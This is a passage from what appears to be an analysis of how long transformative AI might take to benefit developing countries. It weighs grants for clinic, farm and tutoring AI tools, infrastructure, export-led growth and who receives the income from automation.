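| IMF estimate under current conditions | About 1 | About 11 months |

The value of bringing AI sooner falls by a factor of about 350 from the first row to the last. In the first row, $1 billion would have to bring AI to every developing country 23 hours sooner. For a funder who gives that row a 10% chance and expects no value otherwise, it would have to be about ten days sooner. In the last row, it would have to be almost a year sooner, which is far more than anyone should expect from $1 billion.

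Unlike the model, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts also don't show poorer countries falling behind. With rapid AI progress, the median growth forecast is slightly higher for emerging and developing economies than for advanced ones. But populations grow faster in poorer countries, so income per person might not be catching up. The experts gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in emerging and developing economies would reach 11% or more.

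### Do clinic and farm tools shorten the lag?

In the model, a country catches up when machines take over tasks that people do. AI Consult only checks clinical officers' work. If it improves patients' health, that is a good reason to fund it, but in the model better health wouldn't help Kenya catch up, because it doesn't make robots cheaper to run there.

A successful farm adviser could even lengthen the lag, because the lag rule depends on the cost of labour per unit of work, not on wages alone. If good advice lets a farmer grow more maize with the same effort and for the same pay, replacing the farmer with a machine becomes less worthwhile. Automation then arrives later even though the farmer is better off, so a shorter lag is a poor measure of whether a farm tool is useful.

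Schindler and colleagues offer a better argument for farm tools. They expect the benefits to come from filling gaps in farmers' knowledge instead of replacing their labour, and estimate that this could add 0.8 percentage points to the region's productivity over ten years. They cite a study in which farmers who received AI-supported text messages had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher farm incomes than a matched comparison group after one season. These results are more informative than the satisfaction scores from other chat advisers. But the researchers matched farmers instead of assigning them at random, so the farmers who signed up may already have been more capable or motivated.

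Grants for AI tools could still shorten the lag if other people and businesses benefit from the infrastructure and training they fund. A clinic programme might pay for an internet connection that local businesses also use, or train technicians who later work in a factory. These effects are plausible but probably small compared with the obstacles. Schindler and colleagues report that about half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable power, and that 78% of firms have routine outages, which cost them an average of 8.4% of annual sales. More reliable electricity would make almost every machine more useful, so a grant that helped a government improve the supply would address the lag more directly than a grant for a clinic tool.

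Tutoring is more plausibly linked to a country's productivity than clinic tools are, because machines are less useful where engineers and skilled managers are scarce. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) tracked countries' productivity relative to the United States over five-year periods. At the rates they observed, a country in the least productive group would take 79 years on average to leave it if its education and skills were below the median, and 28 years if they were above.

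This doesn't show that better schooling would cut the wait by 51 years. Countries with more education also tend to be richer and already closer to leaving the group. When Imam and Temple controlled for initial productivity and income, the link between education and leaving the group nearly disappeared, although education still predicted faster productivity growth. Timing is also a problem, because a 13-year-old who uses an AI tutor in 2026 will probably start work in the 2030s. If transformative AI comes early, it will have begun to arrive before the tutoring has any effect on the economy.

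Imam and Temple mainly argue that access to AI matters less than the ability to turn it into higher productivity. They estimate that countries take an average of 16 years to leave the lowest group for machinery and other capital, but 44 years to leave the lowest group for productivity. Sub-Saharan Africa's early tractors often stood idle because farmers lacked fuel, credit or repair shops. Mobile phones did much better among fishermen in Kerala, India, who already had to decide where to land their catch. With phones, they could call several markets first and act on the answers immediately.

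The Indian monsoon forecasts have the same advantage, since farmers can respond by planting more or less land. AI Consult has it only when the clinic has the recommended test or medicine. Tools that fit local problems in this way may raise incomes or improve health long before robots arrive, but the $42.6 trillion does not measure these gains.

### Could AI close the gap by itself?

Some people object that the model underestimates how much AI will help. AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it can teach people to use it. For instance, a chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough engineers might manage with an AI adviser. Latham-Proença thinks this is a real reason for hope, but doubts it would overcome low wages, expensive credit and poor infrastructure.

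Under the model's lag rule, the lag would fall from ten years to five without any grants if machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years. Latham-Proença acknowledges that a very fast takeoff and a very long lag don't fit together well.

Rich countries might also regulate AI so heavily that poorer ones catch up. He thinks competition between the United States, China and Europe makes this unlikely. Even if rich democracies held back, he expects the Gulf states or better-off middle-income countries to benefit before the poorest countries do.

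The estimate covers only the 25 years before any catching up begins, so it would stand even if poorer countries then grew faster than rich ones and caught up quickly. That scenario most strongly supports the objection, which some may raise, that the income gap is a brief problem on the way to abundance. Coefficient Giving describes several possible paths after the takeoff. If growth stays high everywhere, the fivefold gap remains. If the boost fades, poorer countries eventually close the gap, but people will have lived for years on much lower incomes. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap could keep widening or money could stop mattering.

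### If automation closes the export route

A more serious worry is that automation will end the factory exports that have made many poor countries richer. According to Rethink Priorities, this route has been reliable partly because factories in developing countries have tended to catch up with the most productive ones, even where governments work badly. The route was already narrowing before modern AI. Between 1990 and 2018, the gains went mostly to small groups of formal firms, while many workers left farming for informal services instead of factories.

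Andersen, commenting on the draft, explains that a poor country could lose the export income it needs to catch up. The few countries that caught up with rich ones used low wages to win export orders, then reinvested the earnings in machines. If robots in rich countries can make the same goods cheaply, a poor country loses the income it would have used to buy its own robots. Some of the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute raised the same concern.

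Latham-Proença shares part of this worry. He expects mineral exports, energy exports and tourism to grow, but doubts that AI would make Ethiopia's clothing factories more competitive. Yet the model leaves out trade and assumes poorer countries' ordinary growth continues at 2.5% a year. If AI destroyed export jobs, growth could fall below that rate long before the AI boost arrived. The loss from the lag would then be larger than the model's estimate, and grants that protected exports or opened new markets might do more good than grants that sped up automation.

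Health and farm tools would not replace those exports. Rethink Priorities compares them with M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families cope with bad times, but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. A clinic tool could be well worth funding for similar benefits, but the M-Pesa comparison is a reason not to credit it with trillions of dollars of economic growth.

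Faster automation might not help ordinary people much either. The model measures benefits by average income, which can rise even if most people get poorer. In its production formula, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks that people still do, provided employers pay them what they add to output. As machines take over all the tasks, that share falls towards zero, and income goes to whoever owns the machines. If foreign companies own the machines in Mali, the country's GDP could grow rapidly while most Malians received little of the income.
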